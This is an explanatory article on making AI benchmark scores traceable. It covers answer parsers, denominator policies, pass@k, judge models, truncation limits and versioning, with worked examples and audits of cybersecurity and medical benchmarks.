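# Traceable scoring for AI model evaluations: metrics, answer parsers, human graders, judge models, adjudication and uncertainty

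## How a model's answer becomes a published score

In an AI evaluation, people give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, grade its answers and report a number, usually a percentage. A benchmark is a set of questions that many teams use so that they can compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a language model (a system that reads and writes text), and customers use the scores to help choose between products.

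Turning a model's text into a percentage involves several choices: how to find the answer in the text, who or what marks it, what to do with a response that breaks off halfway, and how to average the results. Teams that choose differently can report different scores for the same model on the same questions. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe this as normal, with different software packages producing different scores for nominally identical evaluations and recording the details inconsistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance on the problem, and writes in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

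### From question to percentage

An arithmetic benchmark might include this question: "A baker fills three trays with six rolls each and sells every roll for a dollar. How much money does she take in?" Each question or task in an evaluation is called an *item*. The benchmark also includes a *reference answer*, the answer counted as correct, which here is 18.

The evaluators put the question in a *prompt*, which may also contain instructions, a few worked examples and the formatting marks that the particular model expects. The model then writes its *response*. In careful usage, the response is everything the model produced for the item, stored unaltered, not just the part that looks like an answer. Suppose the response here contains two lines of multiplication and ends with the statement that the baker takes in $18.00.

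A computer cannot usefully compare that paragraph with "18". First, a *parser*, also called an answer extractor, finds the final answer, "$18.00". Then *normalisation* rules make equivalent answers look alike. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) lists 18, $18 and 18.0 as forms of one correct answer, and a rule that removes currency signs and trailing zeros turns all of them into 18. The answer now matches, so the response's *verdict*, the result a grader gives to one response, is "correct". The choice of parser can change the score substantially. When Verma applied three parsers to the same frozen set of responses, the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

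The last step is to apply the *metric*, the rule that turns the item results into the reported number. The most common metric is accuracy, the number of correct responses divided by the number of responses that count. A *denominator policy* determines whether missing, cut-off or unreadable answers count. Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives an example with four items. One response is right, one is wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and a grading model returns output for the fourth that the software cannot read as a verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the two scored items. An evaluator who counted all four and treated both failures as wrong answers would report 0.25 from the same files.

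The reason for Inspect's rule is that the crash and the unreadable verdict are faults in the scoring system and provide no information about the tested model. But when the tested model itself fails to answer in the requested format, Inspect's standard parsers mark the response incorrect and keep it in the total.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

A program can score some responses without interpreting them. It can check a single-letter answer for an exact match, or run software that the model has written. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, scores solutions by running tests. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers.

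The baker's question needs a parser followed by a comparison. This method suits short answers that a rule can check but that appear within free text, as most answers to mathematics questions do. Like exact matching, it is fast, cheap and repeatable, but the code will reject a valid answer in a form its programmer did not foresee.

Human graders score responses when no rule could tell a good one from a bad one, for instance when the model has to summarise research or advise a customer. They work from a *rubric*, the written criteria and levels for grading a response, and from *grader instructions*, which cover everything else they need to know, including how to treat doubtful cases. Anthropic considers human grading the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive. Graders also disagree with each other, so an evaluation that relies on them needs *adjudication*, a procedure for settling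 disputed verdicts.

A *judge model* is a language model that grades another model's responses. It receives the item and the response, usually with a rubric or a reference answer, and gives a verdict. *Best Practice* is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends judge models with detailed rubrics for items whose answers no program can verify, provided that evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. A judge model makes mistakes, and it may grade the same response differently on another day.

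Many evaluations combine these methods. Anthropic advises using code wherever possible, a judge model where code will not do, and people sparingly, to check the rest. This is a sound way to control cost and noise, but it carries a risk, noted by the International Network, that a team that has decided to automate its grading will tend to test what machines can easily score, such as arithmetic, rather than what is harder to mark, such as the quality of advice.

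The later steps use an invented evaluation as an example. A tested model answers 600 questions, once each, and a judge model marks each response correct or incorrect. People have also graded a separate *labelled sample* of 200 responses to measure how often the judge errs.

### The score as a formula

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole chain as a single expression, in which each stage works on the output of the one before:

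S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, which contains the items and their reference answers. P is the prompt specification, which turns each item into the text given to the model. I is the inference procedure, which runs the trained model, m, on the prompts to produce responses, under settings such as the maximum length and the amount of randomness in word choice. E is extraction and scoring, which covers every step from the parser to the verdict. A is aggregation, which combines the verdicts into the score, S. In the baker's case, P added the instructions, I produced the paragraph ending in $18.00, E turned that paragraph into the verdict "correct", and A combined that verdict with the others.

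Only one of the six letters on the right-hand side stands for the model, and a change in any of the others can change S even if the model stays the same. With a judge model, E contains a second model with its own prompt and settings, all of which belong in the description of the score.

Published descriptions often don't fully specify how a model's answer becomes a score. Berriche and colleagues divided this process into nine settings, including the prompt template, length limit, parser and denominator policy, and looked for each in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Of the resulting 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the released material on what to run for another eight. The remaining 28 were specified and consistent. In one benchmark, AthenaBench, the score for rating the severity of software flaws is calculated by dividing by a constant, 7.7. This constant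 appears in a configuration file but not in the paper, so readers can't compute the score from the paper alone.

### Re-scoring and re-generation

The formula can be split at the stored responses, R, so that R = I(m, P(D)) and S = A(E(R)). *Re-scoring* means grading R again after changing only a scoring step, say by replacing E with a new version, E′. The score then changes by A(E′(R)) − A(E(R)). Since R is the same in both terms, only the new scoring step can have caused the change. In the invented evaluation, an analyst could list every item whose verdict flipped and read the responses. If all 600 items count, each flip moves the score by a sixth of a percentage point, and the flips together account for the whole change.

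This result is exact only for these 600 responses. The same rule change might hardly affect the score of a model that formats its answers differently.

*Re-generation* means changing something earlier in the chain, such as the prompt or the length limit, and asking the model again, so R changes too. Berriche and colleagues found an example in the CyberMetric benchmark. Its paper specifies a good deal of randomness in the model's choice of words, but the released program uses the default settings. One model, Primus-Merged, scored 17.2% under one configuration and 57.2% under the other, and 274 of the 500 items changed between right and wrong. The setting clearly matters, but random sampling would flip some answers even between two runs with identical settings, and Berriche and colleagues did not repeat the generations to measure how many.

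People sometimes change how a model produces its responses and how those responses are graded at the same time, which makes it hard to tell why the score changed. Anthropic's guide reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher found, among other faults, that the grading rejected "96.12" where the reference answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive software framework to work in, it scored 95%. Anthropic gives only the combined result, so outside readers can't tell how much of the 53-point rise came from better grading. The corrected grading could be applied to the original responses, so re-scoring them before changing the framework would have separated the two effects.

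To be able to rescore a model's answers, a team only needs to keep the responses. Inspect's *Scoring Workflow* lets a team generate responses with scoring switched off and grade the stored log later, as often as it likes and with different judges. By default, the software keeps the old scores when it adds new ones.

Unlike a parser, a judge model may change some of its verdicts when it is run again on the same text under the same rules. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's. With both sets of logs, an outsider can recompute the published score from the original verdicts and treat a second run of the judge as a separate experiment.

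### Traceable scores and valid scores

The word "traceable" comes from the science of measurement. Under the definition NIST has adopted, a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. A shop's scales, for example, are traceable to the international definition of the kilogram. Benchmark scores have no such reference, because there is no agreed unit of reasoning ability. They fit a looser sense of the word, which NIST also notes, where tracing something means knowing its history.

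A score's history has to let an outsider recompute the number from the *score record*, the set of files and fields that the evaluators kept for this. It also has to let the outsider pick any verdict and see which rule, judge model or person produced it. Inspect supports this with separate short reason codes for a response in the wrong format, a refusal to answer and a grader that failed to return a usable verdict, which a zero alone would not distinguish.

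Stored responses also help locate the cause when two reports disagree. Suppose a company and an auditor publish different scores for the same evaluation. The auditor can apply her own scoring to the company's stored responses. If the result matches her published score, the difference in scoring explains the gap. If it matches the company's score, the gap comes from how the two obtained their responses. A result in between means that both scoring and response collection contributed, or that her parser requires a format specified only in her prompt.

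A traceable score can pass all these tests and still be worthless as evidence if it lacks *construct validity*, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. NIST warns its customers that traceability alone does not guarantee fitness for purpose, and the same applies to evaluation scores. Berriche and colleagues, who audit the reliability of scores, say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a valid evaluation.

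Their audit includes SecEval, a benchmark of security knowledge whose released program limits responses to five tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The service that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected every request and returned an error message. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and gave the model 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. Anyone with the stored files could have reproduced the 0.3% exactly, but they could also have opened the files and seen error messages instead of answers, which is a good reason to keep them.

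A mismatch between a benchmark's questions and the claim based on its score is harder to see in the published files. Berriche and colleagues had four language models sort a sample of questions from each of eight benchmarks into those that require recalling a fact and those that require analysis. In four of the benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions required only recall. Even if a developer published every prompt, response and verdict behind a high score on one of those four, a security team would still not know whether the model can work out how an intruder got in.

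## Fixing the metric and its implementation before the run

The purpose of an evaluation should determine its metric. The International Network gives the example of a company that screens job applications with AI. If the company mainly fears missing strong candidates, it should measure the share of strong candidates that the software selects (recall). If it mainly wants to keep weak candidates out, it should measure the share of selected candidates who are strong (precision). The same software can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

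Evaluators have to decide how many points a response can earn, how to combine scores from several attempts at one item, how to combine item scores into a total, and which responses to count. Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer. A team that waits until the results are in will know which answers give the model a higher score, so it should decide before the run.

### Scoring a single response

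Binary scoring gives a response one point or none. Partial credit allows scores in between, and a scale might run from 1 to 5 or measure the distance between the model's numerical answer and the correct one.

Binary scoring is easy to explain but can hide partly correct answers. SecEval, the security benchmark with the five-token limit, has 927 questions with more than one correct option, and a response earns the point only if it names exactly the right set. Berriche and colleagues found that eight models answered between 10.1% and 33.0% of these questions with a single letter. Those responses earned nothing, even when the letter was one of the correct ones. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which has 142 questions on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, also accepts a response only if every field matches. Strictness is easier to defend there because a single wrong field makes a bill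 incorrect.

Berriche and colleagues audited ten models on 48,662 questions in 23 tasks and showed how much partial credit can change a score. One CTI-Bench task asks which group was behind a cyberattack. The released code calculates both a strict score and a lenient one that also credits the names of related groups, but neither is marked as official. Llama-3.3 got 22 of the 50 questions right under the strict rule (44.0%) and 35 under the lenient one (70.0%). The largest difference for any model was 30 points. Berriche and colleagues also report a 70-point gap between CTI-Bench's lenient scores and the strict scores on a similar task in AthenaBench, but the two benchmarks ask different questions, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

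Scales need a stated direction. Both benchmarks also ask models to rate the severity of software flaws. CTI-Bench reports the average error, d, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage, so higher is better:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − d/7.7)

GPT-5.4's average error of 0.98 on CTI-Bench would become 87.3% on AthenaBench's scale. Berriche and colleagues found that models' ranks differed by up to five places between the two conventions, and attribute this to the mismatch in direction and scale. But the conversion keeps models in the same order as long as their errors stay below 7.7, so the mismatch can't fully explain the differences in rank if the reader knows which end of each scale is better. Differences in the questions and parsers could also reorder the models.

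### Combining repeated attempts

Models choose their words partly at random, so evaluators often ask each question several times. They can then report the mean share of correct attempts, take a majority vote, or use *pass@k*, an estimate of the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this metric to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model that writes code. To calculate it, evaluators generate n attempts at an item, where n is at least k, and count the number c that succeed:

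pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed, so the fraction is the chance of picking only failures. The reported score is the average over all items. Evaluators could instead generate just k attempts and check whether any succeeded, but that result would vary more by chance.

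Suppose two models each make five attempts at two items:

| | Correct on item 1 | Correct on item 2 | Mean accuracy | Items with more than half correct | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0% | 70% |

For each item, model B's five attempts form ten possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Model A is the better choice for someone who will ask each question once, and model B for a programmer who can test two attempts and keep the one that works. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

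Pass@k differs more from mean accuracy as k grows. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model that succeeds on 50 of 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%. A very large k makes it more likely that flawed reasoning produces a right answer by chance, which is why *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adds that rankings become unstable when k is close to n. With k = n = 5, model B would score 100% from only one lucky attempt per item.

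The formula also assumes that the n attempts are independent responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises evaluations that instead set n to the number of test cases run on a single program. The result contains no information about what a second attempt would achieve, though it may look like a pass@k score.

"Majority" is ambiguous too. In the table, it means that more than half of the attempts are correct, but many evaluators would instead check whether the model's most common answer is correct. If model B's three wrong answers to each item were all different, its correct answer would be the most common, and its score would rise from 0% to 100%. If two of the wrong answers were the same, they would tie with the correct answer, and the evaluators would need a tie-breaking rule.

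### Combining items and subtasks

A team can weight every item equally, or score each subtask and average the results. The second method gives more weight to items in small subtasks. AusClinBench has five subject areas with between 13 and 52 questions each. Its top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 92.7% when Epstein pooled the items and 93.6% when he averaged the five area scores.

The choice of average hardly matters in this case, but neither average shows that the model scored only 79.2% on the rules for subsidised medicines while scoring at least 92.3% in four other areas. A clinic that wants help with prescriptions should care more about the 79.2% than about either average. The International Network recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

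An average should also combine only comparable measures. Berriche and colleagues left raw errors and partial-credit scores out of their benchmark averages for this reason. Even percentages may not be comparable, because they can have different denominators.

### Which responses count

In another CTI-Bench task, models read a description of a security flaw and name the type of weakness behind it. Gemma-4, an open model from Google, gave a readable answer to only two of the 1,000 questions, and both answers were right. The released scoring rule drops unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scores 100.0% instead of the 0.2% it would get if all 1,000 questions counted.

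Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on SecEval, where every question counts. Its published score for identifying weaknesses is far higher, but counting every question in both tasks reverses the order. Neither comparison is a good guide to what the model knows. When Berriche and colleagues reran both tasks with standardised prompts, settings and scoring, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% and 78.3%.

AthenaBench's severity task also drops unreadable answers. The auditors put them back and gave each the largest possible error, which lowered the affected models' scores by a median of 55.9 points and a maximum of 85.4. A milder penalty would have produced a smaller drop, so the metric's definition should include the penalty. Only one of the eight benchmarks documented its denominator policy.

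*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect. There is a good argument for this rule, since it keeps the denominator at 12,484 for every model and no model can raise its score by declining hard questions. However, the rule also covers software failures, so a model can lose points because a server crashed. Berriche and colleagues, like Inspect, count the tested model's unreadable answers as wrong but leave out items on which the judge model fails.

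The choice of how to score responses without a recognisable answer sometimes matters little. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them and reports that 101,977 of its 102,048 responses received a score. Readers need these counts to see that another policy could change the overall result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In the invented evaluation the choice does matter. The parser finds an answer in 570 of the 600 responses, and the judge marks 420 of them correct:

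420/570 = 73.7% of parsed answers

420/600 = 70.0% of all items

Leaving out the other 30 responses gives the same score as assuming that 73.7% of them were right. Counting them as wrong assumes that none were, and lowers the score to 420/600, or 70.0%. If all 30 had contained correct answers that the parser missed, the score would be 450/600, or 75.0%. The choice could also change a ranking. A second model with 600 readable answers, 430 of them correct, would score 71.7% under both policies. It would rank below the first model if the unreadable responses were left out and above it if they were counted as wrong.

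It is best to choose one of these as the headline score and report the other beside it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does this for language models that imitate survey respondents. Its main results exclude invalid outputs, but these may not be missing at random, so it also reports results that count each one as a failed prediction.

One evaluation may need several denominators. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts unreadable responses as wrong when it measures accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions. It then removes the valid option and measures how often models decline to choose, using only the readable responses. Excluding unreadable responses here is reasonable because they are neither choices nor clear refusals to choose, and the paper gives both rules.

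Repeated attempts raise the same problem within a single item. The protocol for *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) required six responses per question but had no rule for unreadable ones. For the Llama model, 128 of the 1,746 questions analyzed had fewer than six usable responses. The researchers divided by the number of usable responses. This choice affects the result, since four matching answers are 80% of five but only 67% of six.

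A denominator can depend on which other models took part. AusClinBench originally excluded any question that no model had answered correctly, as probably unclear. When Epstein added 15 models, some answered such questions correctly, so those questions returned to the total and counted against the earlier models. The earlier scores changed by up to about 1.4 points, although repairs to two questions account for some of that. A fixed list of questions would avoid this.

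### One metric name, several calculations

"Accuracy on MMLU" is ambiguous. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and there are two common ways to find out which option a model has chosen.

In *generated-answer scoring*, the model writes a response and a parser looks for the letter. *Log-probability scoring* needs no written response. A language model works by giving every possible next token a probability, so the evaluators can look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should appear and take the highest. (Software usually stores the logarithms of the probabilities, hence the name.)

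Verma tried four configurations on the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same model, recorded as Qwen3-14B:

| How the answer was obtained | Worked examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answer, chat formatting | 0 | 77.2% |
| Generated answer, chat formatting | 5 | 75.2% |
| Log-probability, plain text | 5 | 75.8% |
| Log-probability of the first token, chat formatting | Not stated | 21.1% |

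The fourth configuration looked for the letter in the first position of the model's reply. With chat formatting, the model may well start with words such as "The answer is" instead, and the probabilities of the four letters at that position are then a poor guide to which option it would choose. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so 21.1% is evidence of a broken measurement rather than a lack of knowledge.

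The first three scores are within two points of each other. With five worked examples in the prompt, the two scoring methods differed by 0.6 points, less than the effect of adding the examples. A two-point difference is still enough to reverse the ranking of closely matched models.

Verma repeated the comparison between generated answers and log-probabilities under chat formatting on two models besides Qwen. The gap was 56 points for Qwen, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The experiment didn't establish why the gap varied, so readers have no standard correction to apply to somebody else's score. A team that tested its method only on Mistral would probably have thought it sound. Verma recommends checking a few items by hand for each new model family.

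Berriche and colleagues found that some models score higher with generated answers and others with log-probabilities. On the benchmark RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with generated answers and 86.6% with log-probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Across the eight open models, the median difference was just 2.8 points. They couldn't make the comparison for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the services they used to run those models don't provide the necessary probabilities. A ranking that includes such models has to use generated answers for every model, or it will mix two measurements.

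### What to freeze

The International Network considers *preregistration* best practice, in which the team documents, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work with the model to be tested. Verma argues for creating the run's record before launch because a record reconstructed afterwards can miss the setting that changed the score.

For the invented evaluation, the part of this record that covers the metric could be quite short:

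| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item score | 1 if the judge marks the answer correct, otherwise 0 |
| Attempts | One per item, so no voting and no pass@k |
| Formula | 100 × correct ÷ 600, with equal weight for every item, rounded to one decimal place |
| No readable answer | Counts as incorrect; report how many there are, and the score without them |
| Failed request | Send it again; publish no score until all 600 items have a response |
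| Ties | Models with equal scores share a rank |
| Code | Commit identifier of the scoring code and version number of every library |
| Evaluation version | 1.0.0 |

A commit identifier points to one exact saved state of the code, but not necessarily to the versions of the libraries the code calls. A library update can change a default or a rounding rule, so the record needs those versions too. Verma suggests an automatic check that rejects any run whose record lacks a required field or uses a label such as "main", which usually refers to whatever version of the code is newest.

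Without a tie rule, two people can produce different rankings from identical scores. Berriche and colleagues keep tied models in a fixed order, which makes the ranking repeatable but puts one model above another for no real reason, so shared ranks seem fairer.

The record must also specify the rules for extracting answers, the prompt, and any worked examples and their order. When Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

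Freezing a scoring rule before the run can lock in a bad one. AusClinBench at first marked "the entire limb" wrong because the reference answer was "entire_limb". The best protection is a trial run on items that are not in the final evaluation. The International Network calls tuning on the items used for the reported results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's full ability, and keeping the two sets of items separate makes sense for scoring rules too.

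### Changing the rules afterwards

Some mistakes will survive the trial run. When evaluators find one, they should correct the rule, give the evaluation a new version number and say which scores have changed, rather than keep publishing a score they know to be wrong. The International Network suggests *semantic versioning*, which uses three numbers. In version 2.3.1, the 2 would change with a significant redesign, the 3 with an addition or adjustment, and the 1 with a bug fix.

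These version numbers describe the kind of change, not its effect on the scores. In AusClinBench, version 1.2 turned nine free-text questions into multiple-choice ones, and every model's score rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 only added models and left the existing scores unchanged. Version 1.4.1, a change in the last number only, corrected a single reference answer, but when Epstein re-scored the stored responses, every model's score moved up or down by 0.7 points. Epstein addresses this in his table of releases by stating that a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from a later one that only added models.

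The rule for interpreting a score should also be fixed before the run. Before any model ran, Epstein set 90% as the threshold for deciding whether the best model had mastered the Australian rules. He raised it to 95% in September, after seeing results, because he thought an error rate of one in ten was too high for decisions about bills and vaccines. The leading model scored 92.7%, between the two thresholds, so the change could have turned a pass into a fail. Because he published both thresholds and the date of the change, readers can check whether it affected the verdict. It did not, since the result was too uncertain for a verdict under either threshold.

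## Extracting the answer from the response

After choosing a metric, evaluators need a parser to find the answer in each response. Many responses include several lines of working and more than one number. If the parser picks the wrong number, a correct response gets no credit. Parsers also fail more often on some models' responses than on others, so their mistakes can change rankings as well as scores.

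### Five ways to find an answer

A *fixed-marker* parser searches for a specified phrase and extracts what follows it. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with a line such as "Final answer: 18", and the parser returns the number after the colon. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, uses this method. If the marker is missing, its parser uses the last whole number in the response, or the last "True" or "False".

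A *cascade* tries a list of text patterns in order until one matches. Programmers usually write the patterns as *regular expressions*, a compact notation for describing text such as "the word 'answer', perhaps a colon, then one capital letter". The parser in *SEPAL* (2026), a study of collaboration between language models, looks first for explicit markers near the end of the response and then for weaker signs. If the strongest matching pattern occurs several times, the parser takes the last occurrence, which helps when a model revises its answer. Weak patterns need extra conditions. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) accepts a letter in bold or in braces only if there is exactly one, because such formatting doesn't always indicate an answer.

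A *last-number* parser takes the final number in the response. It doesn't require the model to use a specific answer format, but it fails when the model adds a closing remark containing another number.

A *mathematical equivalence checker* compares values instead of characters. Once the expression has been extracted from the response, Math-Verify puts it into a standard form and passes it to SymPy, an algebra software library that can determine that 1/2 equals 0.5. Other checkers allow a tolerance. *EffGen* (2026), which tests small language models, rounds numbers to two decimal places and accepts a difference below 0.01. That suits sums of money, but it would accept 0.001 where the reference answer is 0.004. For short text answers, its fallback tolerates two changed characters, so it would accept 1912 where the reference answer is 1914.

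Evaluators can also have a language model read the response and return the final answer. The model can interpret "eighteen dollars" without a special rule.

These methods can disagree even about a very short text. Suppose a model answers the baker's question, whose reference answer is 18, like this:

> The answer is 3 × 6 × $1. Final answer: eighteen dollars. Over a five-day week that would be $90.

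| Parser | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker: a number directly after "Final answer:" | Nothing | No answer |
| Cascade: the marker, then a number after "answer is" | 3 | Incorrect |
| Last number | 90 | Incorrect |
| Equivalence checker, given the expression after "answer is" | 3 × 6 × 1, which equals 18 | Correct |
| Language model | Probably 18 | Correct |

When extraction fails, the fixed marker produces a blank, which somebody may investigate. The cascade and the last-number rule return a wrong number, which looks just like a mistake by the tested model.

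### One set of responses, several scores

Verma tested parsers on 1,319 frozen responses by the open model Qwen3-8B to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One parser accepted a number only after a marker of four hash signs, so it missed responses that gave the final value elsewhere, and it scored the model at 87.87%. Taking the last number in the response instead found 33 more correct answers and raised the score to 90.37%.

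The third parser looked for phrases such as "answer is", then for an equals sign near the end, and only then for the last number. It gave 54.59%, because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. It did far worse than the most successful rule, taking the last number, because it used that rule only when the earlier patterns matched nothing.

The parser with the highest score isn't necessarily the best. Verma did not compare the three parsers with an equivalence checker, and he warns against treating the last-number rule as generally preferable. A rule's name isn't enough to identify it. In another of his experiments with the same model, benchmark and length limit, the "strict" accuracy is 92.04% instead of 87.87%.

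In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five rules for extracting answers to five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. On MMLU, a strict phrase-matching rule ranked Qwen3-8B above the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. When they let the rule recognise more phrasings, Qwen3-14B came first and Qwen3-8B third. They also show one response on which the rules failed in different ways. The strict rule found nothing, the broader version took an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and another rule, which looked for the last single capital letter, mistook the "C" in a unit of measurement for the model's choice.

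Berriche and colleagues found a larger gap in RedSage-Bench, which reports three metrics for the same responses without saying which is official. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. Exact match requires the output to equal the reference answer, while prefix match accepts any output that begins with it, so a correct letter followed by an explanation can fail exact match but pass prefix match. This case is extreme, as the median gap was 1.3 points across the eight models whose scores depended on the rule.

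They also found a mismatch between the prompt and the parser in CTI-Bench's task on the severity of software flaws. The prompt asks for a coded rating on the final line, but the released parser takes the last rating found anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one rule found a rating, and on 96.5% for Primus-Merged. They would agree whenever a model followed the prompt exactly, so choosing between them partly means deciding how much deviation from the requested format to accept.

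### Responses that stop too early

A parser can't find an answer that the model had no room to write. Verma varied the maximum length of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K and kept everything else fixed:

| Length limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The 0.08% is one correct response out of 1,319. The model could do arithmetic, but it needed about 290 tokens for a typical solution, so that score alone would be misleading. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven final answers, none from wrong to right. It lengthened the average response by only about 1%, because most responses had already ended on their own. A generous limit therefore adds few tokens on average, although a few very long responses could still use many.

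Verma advises evaluators to raise the limit on response length, using a separate set of items, until almost no responses are cut off and the score levels out. They should then publish the limit, the response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit and the conditions that end a response. The right limit depends on the model and the task, so a software default is a poor guide.

Truncation is harder to notice when the parser still extracts an answer from the unfinished text. In one run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens. The model used all its tokens on reasoning and wrote no answer, yet scored 8.4%. The parser must have credited numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

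The same thing happened with answer letters. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, 2.8% to 6.8% of the responses that Jo and colleagues collected contained unfinished reasoning, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. For Qwen3-8B, the last-capital-letter rule still returned a choice in about 96% of these cases, a wrong one in 53.6% and the right one in 42.1%. A phrase-based rule found nothing in 30.7% of Qwen3-32B's unfinished responses, so the problem was at least visible in those cases. The record should include the reason each response ended, taken from the software that ran the model and stored separately from the parser's result.

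A length check would miss another fault in RedSage-Bench. Its released program uses a *stop sequence*, a piece of text that ends the response as soon as the model writes it. The sequence is a line break, and Qwen3.6 writes one in its reasoning before it gives any answer, so the program stored empty responses. Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 points when Berriche and colleagues let it finish, gave it enough tokens and removed the reasoning before looking for an answer. A better parser could extract the answers from Primus-Merged's stored responses, but Qwen3.6 had to generate its responses again because the stored ones were empty.

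### Failure rates differ between models

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then measured how often a pattern parser could find one. The table gives the percentage of failures for five of the models, on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
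|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1% | 6.3% | 54.1% |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B did much worse than the smaller Llama-3 model on mathematics. These rates include responses that hit the 2,048-token limit before reaching an answer, so they don't measure formatting alone.

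A parser that rarely fails to find an answer can still produce an unfair score. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points lower under the pattern method than under the study's reference labels, and it fell about 18 places among the 36 models. Responses in which the parser found nothing accounted for 0.5 of those points. The rest were lost when the extracted answer was compared with the correct one, where "B) Paris", for example, would not match "B". The reference labels came from another language model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 responses, so its errors are much too rare to explain the loss.

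*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares pattern matching with human labels directly. A human annotator read 100 responses per model on each of four benchmarks. On MMLU, pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B by 80% to 79%, while the annotator put Qwen ahead by 85% to 80%. Gemma's lead was a single response, so the reversal itself is slender evidence. The results on GSM8K are harder to dismiss:

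| Model | Pattern matching | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 82% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 90% |

With pattern matching, Gemma scored more than 20 points higher than the other two models on school mathematics, but the annotator found all three within three points of each other. The report attributes such differences to how models present their answers, for instance in bold, in italics or in a box.

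### Should a badly formatted answer count as wrong?

A strict format rule makes most sense when software will read the answer. A program that looks for a number after "Final answer:" can't use a response in another form, even if the mathematics is good. A strict rule is also easy to repeat, and evaluators don't have to guess what the model meant. PetriBench counts responses without an extractable answer as incorrect, as do Inspect's standard parsers.

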